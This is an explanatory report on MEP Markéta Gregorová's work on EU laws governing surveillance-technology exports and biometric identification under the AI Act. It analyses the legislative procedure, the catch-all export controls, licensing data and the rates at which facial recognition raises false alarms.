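# Markéta Gregorová on surveillance technology and the EU AI Act

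## Who Markéta Gregorová is and what power she has had

Markéta Gregorová, born in 1993 in the north Bohemian town of Most, is a Czech politician who has sat in the European Parliament since July 2019. She belongs to the Czech Pirate Party, one of the Pirate parties that grew out of campaigns for a free internet and focus on online privacy and civil liberties. In Parliament she sits with the Greens/European Free Alliance (Greens/EFA), a group of green, regionalist and allied parties. She has worked on or argued over three EU laws affecting surveillance: the rules on exporting surveillance technology, the AI Act of 2024, and the AI Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the AI Act and delayed parts of it. Her role and her power to change the text differed from law to law.

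### From four Pirates to one

Gregorová joined the Czech Pirate Party in about 2011, when she was around eighteen. She studied international relations and European studies in Brno, took a master's degree in public administration and security studies, and worked in marketing and web testing. In 2014 she stood for the European Parliament, third on the party's list, but did not win a seat. In December 2018 she became chair of the European Pirate Party, the alliance of national Pirate parties, and she co-wrote the joint programme that the parties signed in Luxembourg two months later. In the 2019 election she stood second on the Czech list and won a seat. She stepped down as chair that November.

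Four Pirates sat in that Parliament, three Czechs and a German, and they divided the committees among themselves. Patrick Breyer, the German, took civil liberties, and Mikuláš Peksa took industry. Marcel Kolaja was a vice-president of Parliament until January 2022 and then a quaestor, one of the members who look after MEPs' administrative affairs. He also worked on the AI Act in the culture committee. Gregorová spent most of her time in the trade committee. Breyer later wrote that he would never have expected four MEPs from a small party, himself included, to achieve so much.

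The Pirates lost three of their four seats in the June 2024 election. Anja Hirschel, who stood to succeed Breyer, narrowly missed a seat with 0.5 per cent of the German vote, according to *German Pirates will not re-enter EU Parliament*, a report by the digital-rights site netzpolitik.org. Only Gregorová returned. She stayed with Greens/EFA mainly because of the committees it could offer her, according to Volt Europa's *MEP Markéta Gregorová announces close cooperation with the 5 Member Volt delegation* (2024), and arranged to work closely with the five MEPs of Volt, a pan-European party. Her reason was practical, since a lone MEP gets to work on a law through a political group.

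### How the EU makes a law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the proposal. Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, must then agree on an identical text. The treaties allow up to three readings, but Parliament and the Council adopted 86 per cent of proposals at first reading in 2019–2024, according to *Understanding trilogue*, a briefing by Del Monte (2025) for Parliament's research service.

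Inside Parliament the proposal goes to a committee, or to two acting jointly. The committee's coordinators, who speak for the political groups there, assign the file to one group, and that group appoints the rapporteur, the MEP who drafts Parliament's position and leads its negotiations. Each of the other groups appoints a shadow rapporteur, who coordinates the group's amendments and negotiates for it. The European Parliament's *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure* describes both roles. The committee votes on the amended draft and decides whether to open talks with the Council. A tenth of all MEPs can force a vote on that decision in the plenary, where all MEPs sit. By Del Monte's figures, committees adopted 187 first-reading mandates for such talks in 2019–2024. Opponents challenged 20 of them, and none of the challenges succeeded. In another 93 cases that term, the plenary set the mandate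 itself by amending the text.

Parliament, the Council and the Commission then negotiate in closed meetings called trilogues. The rapporteur leads Parliament's team, the committee chair or a vice-chair presides, and the shadow rapporteurs of all political groups can take part. The negotiators work from a four-column table, with one column for each institution's position and one for the developing compromise. Staff handle much of the technical wording between the political meetings. The Council of the EU's *Ordinary legislative procedure* describes the result as informal until each institution has formally approved it. In Parliament, approval requires a single vote in committee and then a vote in plenary.

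By that point an ordinary MEP can do very little. Members may still table amendments in plenary, but if one passes, Parliament has to renegotiate with the Council. The EU's General Court observed in a 2018 case about access to trilogue papers that most of these deals go through without substantial amendment. Research that Del Monte cites attributes this partly to negotiators' strong mandates, and partly to the fact that Parliament would weaken its position in later talks if it broke its word.

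The AI Omnibus shows how quickly this can move. The Commission proposed it in November 2025. According to a timeline by EPRS (2026), Parliament's research service, the Council settled its mandate on 13 March 2026, Parliament adopted its position on 26 March, the negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and Parliament approved the deal on 16 June. An MEP who wanted something new in Parliament's position had to get it in before 26 March, and the trilogue phase that followed lasted six weeks.

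A rapporteur has the most influence, because everyone else reacts to the rapporteur's draft, but cannot dictate the outcome. A rapporteur needs a majority in committee and in plenary, and in trilogue defends the mandate that colleagues voted for, regardless of personal opinion.

A shadow rapporteur's influence depends on whether the rapporteur needs the shadow's group's votes and on how much the first draft leaves open. The draft on the AI Omnibus left a good deal open. Agence Europe reported in *MEPs present first amendments to text on revision of AI Act* that it contained only the points on which its two rapporteurs could agree, and the news agency expected the shadow rapporteurs' amendments to fill it out.

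Everyone else can table amendments in the committees where they sit, lobby colleagues, speak and vote. The Pirates, with four members, were too few to propose amendments in plenary on their own. Only the responsible committee, a political group or a minimum number of members may do so, and that minimum was 38 when AALEP's *General Revision of the Rules of Procedure in the EP* described the rule.

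All this makes credit hard to assign. Parliament publishes its mandates and votes, but the trilogues in between are poorly documented. In the same 2018 judgment, the General Court complained about the lack of detailed and uniform minutes. When an MEP takes credit for a concession won in a trilogue, outsiders can often rely only on the negotiators' accounts.

### Her place in the three negotiations

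Of these three laws, Gregorová was rapporteur only for the one on exports of dual-use items, which are products, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, including surveillance tools. She got the file early in her first term, after the committee and plenary stages were over, and led the negotiations with a mandate that the previous Parliament had settled. EUobserver's *Markéta Gregorová, 30*, a profile from the end of that term, quotes her as saying that she went "straight into trilogues", which she found challenging. Rapporteur is the strongest role an MEP can have on a law, but she took it on too late to write the first draft.

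She held no such post on the AI Act. The rapporteurs were Brando Benifei and Ioan-Dragoş Tudorache. Kolaja was the Pirate with a formal role, drafting the culture committee's opinion, a set of proposed changes for the lead committees to consider. The European Parliament (2023) names all three on the cover of its report. The shadow rapporteur for Greens/EFA in the internal market committee was Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, according to Venice International University's *Artificial intelligence act*. Gregorová was an ordinary member of the Pirate delegation. Her colleagues spoke for the party in its press releases. Kolaja comes first in European Pirate Party's *Historic vote* (2023), and Breyer in European Pirate Party's *Pirates* (2024), which announced that the delegation would vote against the final text. Parliament adopted it by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to a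 press release that IEU Monitoring (2024) reproduced. The delegation's four votes could not have changed that result. Any influence the Pirates had on the AI Act came earlier, and mostly through people other than Gregorová.

By 2026 Gregorová was negotiating again, this time on the AI Omnibus. She negotiated for Greens/EFA in the civil liberties committee, and van Sparrentak did so in the internal market committee, according to *Nudifier ban*, the group's press release on the final vote. The rapporteurs were Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, and Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, as Agence Europe's *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act* (2026) reported. Gregorová was a substitute member of her committee. Substitutes vote only when a full member is away, but a group can still assign them a file.

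In a column on ParlamentníListy.cz's *Nejlepší možný štít evropské ekonomiky* page, Gregorová told Czech readers that she had managed to push through the law's ban on apps that make nude pictures of real people. As a shadow rapporteur, she can fairly claim a share of the credit, but the ban also needed the support of both rapporteurs, a majority of MEPs and the Council.

### What she thinks a lone Pirate is for

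In an interview with netzpolitik.org shortly after the 2024 election, published as *You can make a change even if you are low in numbers*, Gregorová called her position a little lonely. She mostly described a loss of staff, because four MEPs had brought four offices, with dozens of people in all who could share research. But she no longer had to bargain with three colleagues over committees. She kept trade and added industry, which had been Peksa's committee, and civil liberties, which had been Breyer's. She also expected to take over many of Breyer's files.

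The best known of these was "chat control", the critics' name for a proposed law that could require providers to scan private messages for images of child sexual abuse. Breyer had been the Greens' shadow rapporteur on it, and Gregorová said she was putting her name forward to succeed him. Asked whether she looked forward to the work, she answered, "Absolutely not." She hoped the proposal would stay stalled in the Council, where governments had not managed to vote on it. She counted the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, among the best legislation Parliament had produced in ten years.

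Markéta Gregorová, the Pirates' one MEP, sits with the Greens and works with Volt, but she still saw a need for a separate Pirate party. She said that other parties may hold similar views on digital rights, but the Pirates put the subject first, and she thought that hardly anyone else in Parliament paid it much attention. She had just read Yasha Levine's book *Surveillance Valley*, which traces the internet back to American military and surveillance projects. As a Pirate for thirteen years, she found it painful. She concluded that no right online comes by default and people have to fight for every one.

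She also said that Parliament's position on chat control would have been vastly different without about seven people who were really keen on stopping it. Few MEPs follow a technical file closely, so those who do can work together across party lines and persuade their groups to follow them. This fits the known procedure, in which a group tends to follow its shadow rapporteur on a file that most of its members have not read. But the number is her own estimate, about a fight in which she had taken a side. One of the seven or so was presumably Breyer, who had a seat in the negotiations, so the example is better evidence of the influence of a few determined negotiators than of backbenchers.

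### Ukraine, Russia, China

Her main subject is Ukraine rather than digital rights. In the same interview she named Ukraine as her "number one priority"; she had been there twice in the previous month, in Kharkiv and at the eastern front. She described the trade committee as a way to open EU markets to Ukraine and Moldova, and the industry committee as a way to get ammunition to Ukraine. She said China had kept Russia's war economy afloat for two years while Europe carried on with business as usual.

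Her official posts cover the same subjects. In spring 2026 the European Parliament's *Markéta Gregorová* page listed her as a full member of the trade committee and a substitute in industry, in civil liberties and in a special committee on protecting European democracy. It also listed her as vice-chair of the delegations for China and for Euronest, the assembly that links Parliament with the EU's eastern neighbours, and as a substitute in those for Russia, Belarus and the South Caucasus. Her group's own page, Greens/EFA's *Markéta Gregorová*, differs in listing her as an ordinary member of the China delegation and a substitute in the constitutional affairs committee. She also belongs to the Inter-Parliamentary Alliance on China, an international network of legislators. IPAC's *Markéta Gregorová MEP* lists surveillance among her main topics, along with human rights, disinformation, cybersecurity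 and relations with Russia. EUobserver's list of her most important files from the first term covers a similar range: export controls, a cybersecurity directive, a trade instrument against economic coercion, tariff relief for Ukraine and Moldova, and semiconductors.

This affects how she approaches surveillance. Like most digital-rights campaigners, Gregorová starts from the citizen and the state that watches him, but she told netzpolitik.org that in taking on the digital files she was staying in the field of security, "especially external security". She wanted a European commissioner who would deal with hybrid threats, disinformation and foreign interference and leave migration to somebody else. Export controls on surveillance technology involve both digital rights and external security, because the watched citizen lives under a foreign government and the equipment comes from Europe. She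 has kept working on the subject, and in June 2026 she criticised her own country's licences for such exports in ParlamentníListy.cz's *Gregorová (Piráti): Česko vyváželo sledovací technologie do Iráku a Pakistánu*. The two concerns can also conflict. A politician who worries about Russian sabotage has some reason to want capable police and intelligence services at home, but in the netzpolitik.org interview she counted more money for Europol and stronger intelligence services as moves against digital rights.

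### Checking one face and searching a crowd

Much of the dispute over surveillance, at home and abroad, concerns biometric identification, which means identifying people by their face, fingerprints, voice, gait or another bodily trait. Facial recognition software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers called a template and measures how similar it is to templates already on file. If the similarity passes a threshold the operator has chosen, the system reports a match.

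A phone that unlocks when its owner looks at it compares the face in front of it with the template the owner stored. The AI Act calls this one-to-one check biometric verification. A camera used to find wanted people in a station concourse compares each passer-by with every entry in a database. The passers-by haven't claimed an identity and usually don't know they are being checked. The AI Act calls this kind of search remote biometric identification.

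A false match is much more likely in the station than on the phone. If the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, a stranger who picks up the phone has a one-in-a-million chance of unlocking it. In the station, the same software compares each passer-by with a watchlist of 10,000 people. For someone who is not on the list, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1 per cent. If 50,000 people cross the concourse in a day, the police get roughly 500 false alarms. Even if 20 people on the list also walked through and the system caught them all, about 96 per cent of the alarms would be wrong. These numbers are only an illustration, and they treat errors as independent, which in practice they are not. The operator can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the system will then miss more of the people on the list.

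Better software would ease that problem, but others also object that the camera reads everybody's face to find a few people, and better software would not change that. Campaigners use the term "biometric mass surveillance" for identifying or tracking people in public in this way without prior suspicion of each person. A camera that flags unusual behaviour, such as loitering, differs because it need not identify anyone.

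The AI Act also distinguishes identification by when it happens. "Real-time" identification compares faces while people are still on the scene, so that an officer can stop them. The Act counts short delays as real time so that the police can't escape the rules by waiting a few minutes. "Post" identification works on recordings, hours or years later. It lets the police choose afterwards whom to look for, and search old footage to find out who attended a demonstration.

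## Controlling exports of surveillance technology

During the Arab Spring of 2010 and 2011, several governments in the region tracked protesters with equipment that European companies had sold them. The EU regulation then in force, from 2009, covered dual-use items but had no specific category for surveillance technology. A company needed a licence to export items on a control list, which the EU took from international agreements. The relevant agreement for surveillance equipment is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 member states agree on which military and dual-use goods to control. Russia belongs to it, but Israel and China, which both have large surveillance industries, do not. The members added interception equipment and hacking tools in 2012 and 2013. Companies could usually export newer technology from the EU without a licence until the members agreed to list it.

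### The fight over the text

In September 2016 the Commission proposed two remedies. The EU would put some surveillance systems on its own list without waiting for Wassenaar, and it would introduce a catch-all control, which can require a licence for an unlisted item because of how the buyer is likely to use it. A leaked draft had named biometrics among the technologies covered, but the published proposal dropped the word and defined the new category around hacking, as tools for "covert intrusion" into information and telecommunication systems. *The new rules for export control of cyber-surveillance items in the EU* (van Daalen, van Hoboken and colleagues, 2021), a study for the Dutch foreign ministry, traces the history of both remedies.

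Klaus Buchner, a German member of Greens/EFA, was Parliament's rapporteur. The position Parliament adopted in January 2018 kept the focus on hacking tools but widened the grounds for control, so that a human rights violation no longer had to be "serious". Several governments objected to any list that applied only in the EU and wanted to leave the matter to Wassenaar. Industry groups warned that such a list would drive technology companies out of Europe, and that exporters could not be expected to judge human rights risks in their everyday business. The Council had no position until October 2019, and that position mentioned cyber-surveillance only in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law.

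Gregorová took over in July 2020 and worked from Buchner's mandate for about four months before the negotiators reached a deal on 9 November. She shared the lead with Bernd Lange, the German Social Democrat who chaired the trade committee. *Dual use goods*, the European Parliament's press release on the deal, says she had led the negotiating team since July but calls Lange the head of the delegation. Parliament did not secure the EU list, but it got cyber-surveillance back into the binding articles, with a catch-all control and a duty to publish licensing data.

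Gregorová's claims about the result varied. On the day of the deal, she said that the EU "will control the export of biometric surveillance". On 25 March 2021, the day of the final vote, her Greens/EFA group's press release *New rules make export of surveillance technology more difficult* quoted her as saying that China's leaders and other authoritarian regimes could "no longer easily import facial recognition" from the EU.

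In the chamber that afternoon, Gregorová also conceded that the recast "does not reinvent dual-use export controls" and was a stepping stone, not the final destination, according to the European Parliament's transcript, *Kontrol med udførsel, overførsel, mæglervirksomhed, teknisk assistance og transit* (2021). She said the negotiators had listened to business and narrowed the new controls to a small fraction of exports. She also said that the EU could not stop the spread of surveillance technology without other democracies, that the Commission needed more staff, and that exporters needed guidelines on time. But she told MEPs that the new rules together would mean that powerful European surveillance technology "does not end up in the hands of dictators", which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the speech.

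Gregorová spent much of her time on China. She said the Chinese Communist Party silenced opposition at home with technology it had legally bought from European companies or copied from them, and she asked governments to use the new articles against it. Her model was the Cold War committee through which Western states had restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. She then asked Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioner present, what resources the Commission would provide. According to the European Parliament's *Controle op de uitvoer, de overbrenging, de tussenhandel, de technische bijstand* (2021), he answered that the Commission took the matter very seriously and would welcome Parliament's continued interest, but he named no staff or budget.

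Parliament approved the law by 642 votes to 37, with 9 abstentions. Gregorová said afterwards that "dictators will now find it harder" to get European tracking technology, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament approves regulation on export controls for dual-use items*. The Council approved the law in May, and the rules took effect on 9 September 2021, according to European Sources Online.

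### From the control list to the catch-all

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) requires a licence to export anything on the control list in Annex I, regardless of how the buyer intends to use it. The surveillance entries include devices that intercept mobile phone traffic and track phones, systems that map who communicates with whom across a national network, and the equipment used to deliver and control spyware.

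Exporters must work out whether an unlisted product is a cyber-surveillance item. Article 2 defines this as a dual-use item "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons". The surveillance must work through data from computer or communication systems, which the item may monitor, extract, collect or analyse. The definition generally excludes products for purely commercial purposes such as billing, marketing or network security.

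If the product meets the definition, the catch-all in Article 5 applies, and what matters then is who knows what:

- If the national authority tells the exporter that the item is or may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law, the exporter needs a licence.
- If the exporter learns from its own checks that the item is intended for such a use, it must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence.
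- If the exporter only has grounds for suspicion, Article 5 does not oblige it to do anything, but a member state may require a licence in such cases under national law.

The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items* (2024), which the Commission issued to help exporters, define being "aware" as having positive knowledge of the intended misuse. The mere possibility of misuse is not enough, but exporters are still expected to investigate and may not ignore the risk. Even if a company asks, a foreign ministry is unlikely to say that it wants the software for repression. Clare Daly, an Irish MEP from the Left group, welcomed the catch-all in the 2021 debate but found it hard to imagine anyone admitting to such a purpose.

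The licensing authority of the country where the exporter is established decides on the export licence application. Neither the Commission nor Parliament has a vote. The authority must consider foreign policy, the intended use, the risk that the goods will end up elsewhere, and the EU's common criteria for arms exports, which include human rights. It does not have to refuse a licence when the destination country's human rights record is bad.

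A government that uses the catch-all must also share the details with the other governments, unless it considers the transaction too sensitive. The others then have 30 working days to review the information. If one country has refused a sale, another country's authority must consult it before licensing an essentially identical one. The second country may still approve the sale, but it must explain its decision to the other governments and the Commission.

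The Commission publishes the item and, where appropriate, the destination only if all member states notify that the same kind of transaction needs a licence. On the day of the vote, the European Parliament promised in a press release, *Parliament agrees to new EU export rules on dual use items*, that the law would lead to an EU list going beyond the international ones. This procedure is the closest thing in the law to such a list, and a single government can prevent an item from being published by not sending a notification.

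A government that wants to move faster can act alone under Article 9, which allows it to control unlisted items for human rights reasons. Article 10 then allows the authorities of other member states to require licences based on that government's list. Germany and Spain have used national lists to cover data-retention systems, which store surveillance data for the police and intelligence services to use later.

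The Commission must publish an annual report that includes, for cyber-surveillance items, the number of applications by item, the member states that handled them, the destinations, and the decisions.

### Selling face recognition to a foreign police force

Suppose a company in an EU country wants to sell face-recognition software to the police of a country that jails demonstrators. The police would use it to match faces in stored street-camera footage against the national identity-card register.

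Face recognition as such is not on the control list, so the company has to decide whether its software is a cyber-surveillance item. The guidelines list advertising a product for covert surveillance as a red flag. A brochure about airport check-in would instead suggest that the software is not such an item. If the company concludes that the definition does not cover its software, it has no further obligations under Article 5, and the authority may never hear of the sale. Van Daalen and colleagues wanted exporters at least to document such a conclusion.

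If the company decides that the software is covered, it has to look at the buyer. Red flags include misuse of similar products elsewhere and a buyer's obvious ties to a government with a record of repression. If the company finds a tender document showing that the police want to identify and arrest people at opposition rallies, it must notify the authority. If it finds only that the country has a poor record, it can argue that it has no positive knowledge of what this police force intends. The authority can still demand a licence, but only if it knows about the deal. If the company applies for a licence, the authority checks for refusals by other member states, weighs the risks, and grants or refuses the licence.

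So the seller makes the first two judgments, and it has a commercial interest in both. The Dutch news site De Correspondent reported in 2019 that two Dutch companies had sold face-recognition technology to China's Ministry of Public Security. In 2020, Amnesty International reported three cases of exports from France, Sweden and the Netherlands to Chinese state-linked agencies. Van Daalen and colleagues describe the reports as a main trigger of the Dutch debate about such exports.

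### Does "covert" leave face recognition out?

On the day they passed the law, MEPs disagreed about whether it covered face and emotion recognition. Lange told the chamber that the negotiators had made sure it did. Manuela Ripa, a German MEP speaking for Gregorová's group, called the law a Pyrrhic victory. She said that the definition and the catch-all apply only to covert surveillance, and that most surveillance systems, such as cameras, are in plain view. In her reading, programs that identify a regime's opponents could still be exported.

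Ripa blamed the Council for years of obstruction and its German presidency for a rushed finish. The word "covert", however, was in the Commission's proposal, and Parliament had kept it. The proposal's phrase "covert intrusion" would have excluded face recognition more clearly than the final text does, because searching camera footage does not involve breaking into anything. The Council replaced "intrusion" with "surveillance", and Gregorová's claim about biometrics now depends on that wording, although the Council had resisted the controls. A recital mentions biometric data, but in connection with tools that break into networks or inspect the traffic on them.

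Van Daalen and colleagues defend a broad reading, under which surveillance is covert when a person does not know whether and how someone is using information about her to target her specifically. For example, someone who walks past a visible camera knows that it is filming, but not that the police will run her face through a database that evening. They would still exclude the camera itself, because it collects images from a street rather than from an information system, but software that analyses the images could be covered.

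The guidelines partly support this. Under them, surveillance can be covert, even in a public place, if the authorities use the data for purposes people don't know about. An example might be police later searching for demonstrators in footage from a camera that people think is there for traffic. The guidelines say that face recognition used to analyse stored video "could fall within the scope" of the definition, and tell exporters to examine carefully whether the software was specially designed for covert surveillance.

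The requirement that a product be "specially designed" for covert surveillance is probably a bigger obstacle than the word "covert". Van Daalen and colleagues, drawing on Wassenaar drafting rules from 1996, would count a product as specially designed if its design includes particular features for covert surveillance. The guidelines require covert surveillance to have been the main purpose of its development. General face-recognition software, which a company can sell to airports and banks as well as to police forces, would often not meet the guidelines' requirement, so its maker would not need to address whether the surveillance is covert.

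SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reviewed the guidelines in the week they came out and found it hard to see how a system that draws on publicly visible cameras could count as specially designed for covert surveillance. Seven human rights and press freedom organisations had anticipated this problem in a joint statement on the day of the vote, Access Now's *New EU Dual Use Export Control Rules Finally Adopted*. They asked governments to put biometric identification systems on the control list and to interpret them as cyber-surveillance, which suggests that the text had not already done so.

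Gregorová's November 2020 claim was therefore too strong. Under the law, a government can control some exports of biometric surveillance technology if it interprets the definition broadly and learns of the sale in time. The law doesn't require a licence for face recognition as such, and the non-binding guidelines leave hard cases to each national authority.

### What the licensing data show

The guidelines that Gregorová had wanted on time appeared in October 2024, three years after the rules took effect. Companies had asked for case studies and concrete examples of products that might need a licence, but did not get them. SIPRI reported the same month that use of the catch-all had been "limited to date", but gave no number. It suggested that exporters did not know how to apply the catch-all.

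The most recent figures cover 2024 and come from the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026):

| Cyber-surveillance items | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences granted | 330 | 293 |
| Applications refused | 20 | 13 |
| Refusals as a share of decisions | about 6% | about 4% |

Of the 320 applications in 2024, 233 were for telecommunications interception systems, which are on the control list and would have needed a licence even without the catch-all. The totals do not show how many of the others, if any, came through Article 5. A low refusal rate may mean that authorities are lenient, or that companies do not apply when they expect a refusal. Outsiders would need to know which products were exported to which recipients to tell the difference.

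In her 2021 speech, Gregorová said that the new transparency rules would free the hands of journalists and watchdogs. But the Commission's published data lacked the detail needed to assess individual exports, so Human Rights Watch asked all 27 member states for their records under freedom of information rules, in a series of requests that ran from late 2024 to early 2026. Its report *Looking the Other Way* (2026) says that many authorities refused or answered only in part, citing trade secrets, national security or international relations. The answers it received showed regular exports to countries with well-documented histories of abuse, including surveillance technology from Bulgaria to Azerbaijan and from Poland to Rwanda.

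Human Rights Watch puts much of the blame on another set of Commission guidelines, from January 2024, which tell governments how to report their licences. It argues that these guidelines removed most of the value of the transparency rules. The Commission replied that publishing combined data could breach commercial confidentiality because few companies export such items, according to Quartz (2026). That argument has some merit in such a small market, but it also means that the public learns least where a few sellers dominate. Human Rights Watch also criticises the regulation itself because it only requires authorities to "consider" the destination's human rights record.

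Gregorová could not have prevented this failure from her seat in Parliament once the law had passed, though she had negotiated a text that left licensing to national governments. By June 2026 she was publicly criticising Czech licences for surveillance exports to Iraq and Pakistan. The Commission's formal evaluation of the regulation was due in September 2026, and the Commission had told Human Rights Watch that it would start work as early as May. The evaluation cannot change the law by itself, but it may lead to a proposal for a new one.

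### Pegasus

In July 2021, two months before the new rules took effect, news outlets reported that buyers of Pegasus had used it against journalists and human rights activists around the world. Pegasus is a program that secretly takes over a phone, and its maker, the Israeli company NSO Group, sells to governments.

The case shows the limits of the regulation. The control list requires a licence for EU exports of systems for running such spyware, regardless of how "covert" is interpreted. But a sale from Israel to a government elsewhere is not an EU export. An EU-based middleman who arranged it would be a broker under Article 6, and someone who trained the buyer's staff would be providing technical assistance under Article 8. Both articles require a licence only for uses connected with weapons of mass destruction, arms embargoes or illegally exported military goods. They don't include repression,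 which can trigger the licence requirement in Article 5. Export law also doesn't govern how police in the EU use spyware that their own government buys.

Parliament's committee of inquiry, PEGA, worked from 2022 to 2023. It is unclear what part, if any, Gregorová played in it. SIPRI reported in October 2024 that the Commission was drafting a response to Parliament's recommendations, and that the response would reportedly focus on misuse by national authorities inside the EU. SIPRI wanted Parliament to press for a common approach to the export, purchase and use of surveillance tools. In May 2026 Human Rights Watch still found that the EU was doing too little to stop sales to abusive governments.

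## The attempt to ban biometric mass surveillance in the AI Act

In April 2021, a month after Parliament passed the export rules, the Commission proposed the AI Act, which would cover police use of the same technology inside the EU. The draft banned police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces, with three exceptions. Police could use it to look for victims of crime, including missing children, to try to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to search for suspects in any of 32 kinds of offence if the offence carried a maximum sentence of at least three years. A court or an independent authority had to agree first. The draft did not ban searches of recordings.

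### Four Pirates, four statements

The Pirate delegation replied the same day with a joint press release, Patrick Breyer's *Commission's proposal for regulation on AI opens door for biometric mass surveillance*. It demanded a full ban and included a separate statement from each of the four MEPs.

Breyer called the procedural requirements "a mere smokescreen" and said that most Europeans opposed facial recognition in public. He cited a YouGov poll that the Pirates had commissioned in ten EU countries, in which 55 per cent of respondents rejected biometric mass surveillance. Kolaja said the exemptions were wide enough for governments to exploit, and promised to work on the text in Parliament. Peksa wrote mostly about public access to training data.

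Gregorová started from the position that the EU should lead in developing, researching and using AI. She said that governments, militaries and businesses had "no choice but to advance on artificial intelligence" if they were to do their work and keep up with rivals. In her view, the law had to allow this while preventing a "digital mass-surveillance dystopia" of the kind she saw in authoritarian countries, through strictly enforced safeguards on the riskiest uses, "without possible loopholes".

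Gregorová did not mention biometrics or ask for a ban in her own words. Unlike a ban, safeguards let the police use a live system under certain conditions, and the Commission could have answered that its draft was full of them. Her statement doesn't contradict the delegation's demand, but Breyer and, on the exemptions, Kolaja made the arguments for the ban.

In a non-binding report on AI in criminal law that autumn, Parliament supported a ban on police processing of biometric data that leads to mass surveillance in public spaces. Breyer had negotiated the report for his group. In Greens/EFA's *European Parliament votes for ban on biometric mass surveillance*, he called the vote a breakthrough and a message for the AI Act.

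### Parliament's ban of June 2023

On 14 June 2023 Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the Act. The position removed all three exceptions for live identification and extended the ban beyond the police to anyone using such a system in a public space. Police could still search recordings, but only with a judge's permission and in connection with a serious crime already committed. A separate attempt to ban automated surveillance of people's behaviour failed by 277 votes to 306, with 38 abstentions.

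In the European Pirate Party's press release, Breyer called the ban on live surveillance "a historic success for the civil rights movement". Kolaja welcomed the limits on emotion recognition and social scoring (rating people by their behaviour). Gregorová wrote that online freedom had been a Pirate theme from the beginning and that other parties gave it little or no attention. She welcomed the Act as "an important starting point for further work" and said that the next task was dialogue with governments and the public. She again did not mention biometrics. The statements were all favourable, but they do not show how each member voted.

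### What Article 5 allows

The national governments got the exceptions back in the trilogue that ended in December 2023. Under Article 5(1)(h) of the final Act, which has applied since February 2025, police may not use real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces unless it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- searching for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
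- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding or identifying a suspect in one of 16 kinds of serious offence, such as murder, rape, terrorism or armed robbery, where national law sets a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A country that wants to use the exceptions must first pass its own law, which may be stricter than the Act. The police must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. For each use they then need permission from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decisions are binding. In an urgent case they can start at once, but they must apply within 24 hours, and if permission is refused, they must stop and delete the data and results. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, with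 limits on time, place and the people covered. They may not make a decision that harms someone solely because of a match by the software.

The rules for recordings are much looser. The Act treats "post" identification as high-risk but does not prohibit it. To search for a particular suspect, police need approval from a court or an administrative authority, which they can request up to 48 hours after they start. They need no approval for a first attempt to identify an unknown suspect if they rely on objective facts linked to the offence. The Act forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, the threat of a crime or a missing person, but it does not require the crime to be serious. In *EU Parliament votes on AI Act*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Vieth-Ditlmann and Aszódi (2024) objected that a vague reference to the threat of an offence could now be enough. They also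 pointed to the general exemption for national security, which governments can invoke to avoid the Act altogether.

The result on live identification is closer to the Commission's draft than to Parliament's position, though somewhat narrower than the draft. The list of offences is half as long, and the minimum sentence is a year higher. Parliament lost most of what it had asked for on recordings.

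### The votes of 2024

Parliament's two lead committees approved the deal in February 2024. Patrick Breyer and Kolaja, who each sat on one of the committees, opposed the deal in Breyer's *Pirates don't support flawed AI Act*. Breyer argued that more than 6,000 people were wanted under European arrest warrants for the offences listed in the Act, so the police could always justify watching any public space in Europe.

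Breyer's description goes further than the Act's text. A court would have to accept that scanning a particular square was strictly necessary to find a particular person, and limit the operation in time and place. But the Act sets no maximum length for an authorisation or size for a watchlist, so a lenient court and a permissive national law could together allow something close to what he described.

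Before the plenary vote on 13 March, the European Pirate Party announced that its MEPs would vote against the law. Kolaja said that the governments had added a section that "explicitly legalises" an Orwellian tool. Article 5 legalises nothing by itself, because without a national law the ban applies in full. Breyer warned that the new technologies, including face recognition on recordings to pursue petty offences, would be available to "illiberal governments such as Hungary's". The announcement covered Gregorová as a member of the delegation, but it contained no statement from her and, because it preceded the vote, does not show how she voted.

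### Does face recognition get it wrong 99 per cent of the time?

Breyer said in June 2023 that the technology had "false alarm rates as high as 99%". The figure can be correct only as the share of alarms that are false. In 2021 he and Greens/EFA had both called it an error rate, which sounds as if the software misreads nearly every face.

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera. The police are looking for 10 of them, and the software finds 9. How many of its alarms are false depends on how often it wrongly flags one of the other 99,990:

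| Others wrongly flagged | False alarms | Correct alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1,000 | 9 | about 99% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 9 | about 92% |
| 1 in 6,000 | about 17 | 9 | about 65% |

In the first row, the software makes about 1,001 mistakes, including the wanted person it missed, so it classifies 99 per cent of passers-by correctly. But 99 per cent of its alarms are false, because almost nobody in the crowd is wanted.

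Early police trials came close to Breyer's figure. South Wales Police received 2,470 alerts at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, and 2,297 of them (93 per cent) were wrong. The software has improved a great deal since. The last row of the table uses the rate that Britain's National Physical Laboratory reported in 2023 for the system that the London and South Wales forces used, with a watchlist of 10,000 people. London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and reported that 10 of its 2,077 alerts (about 0.5 per cent) were false. The force sets a high threshold and chooses where to put its cameras.

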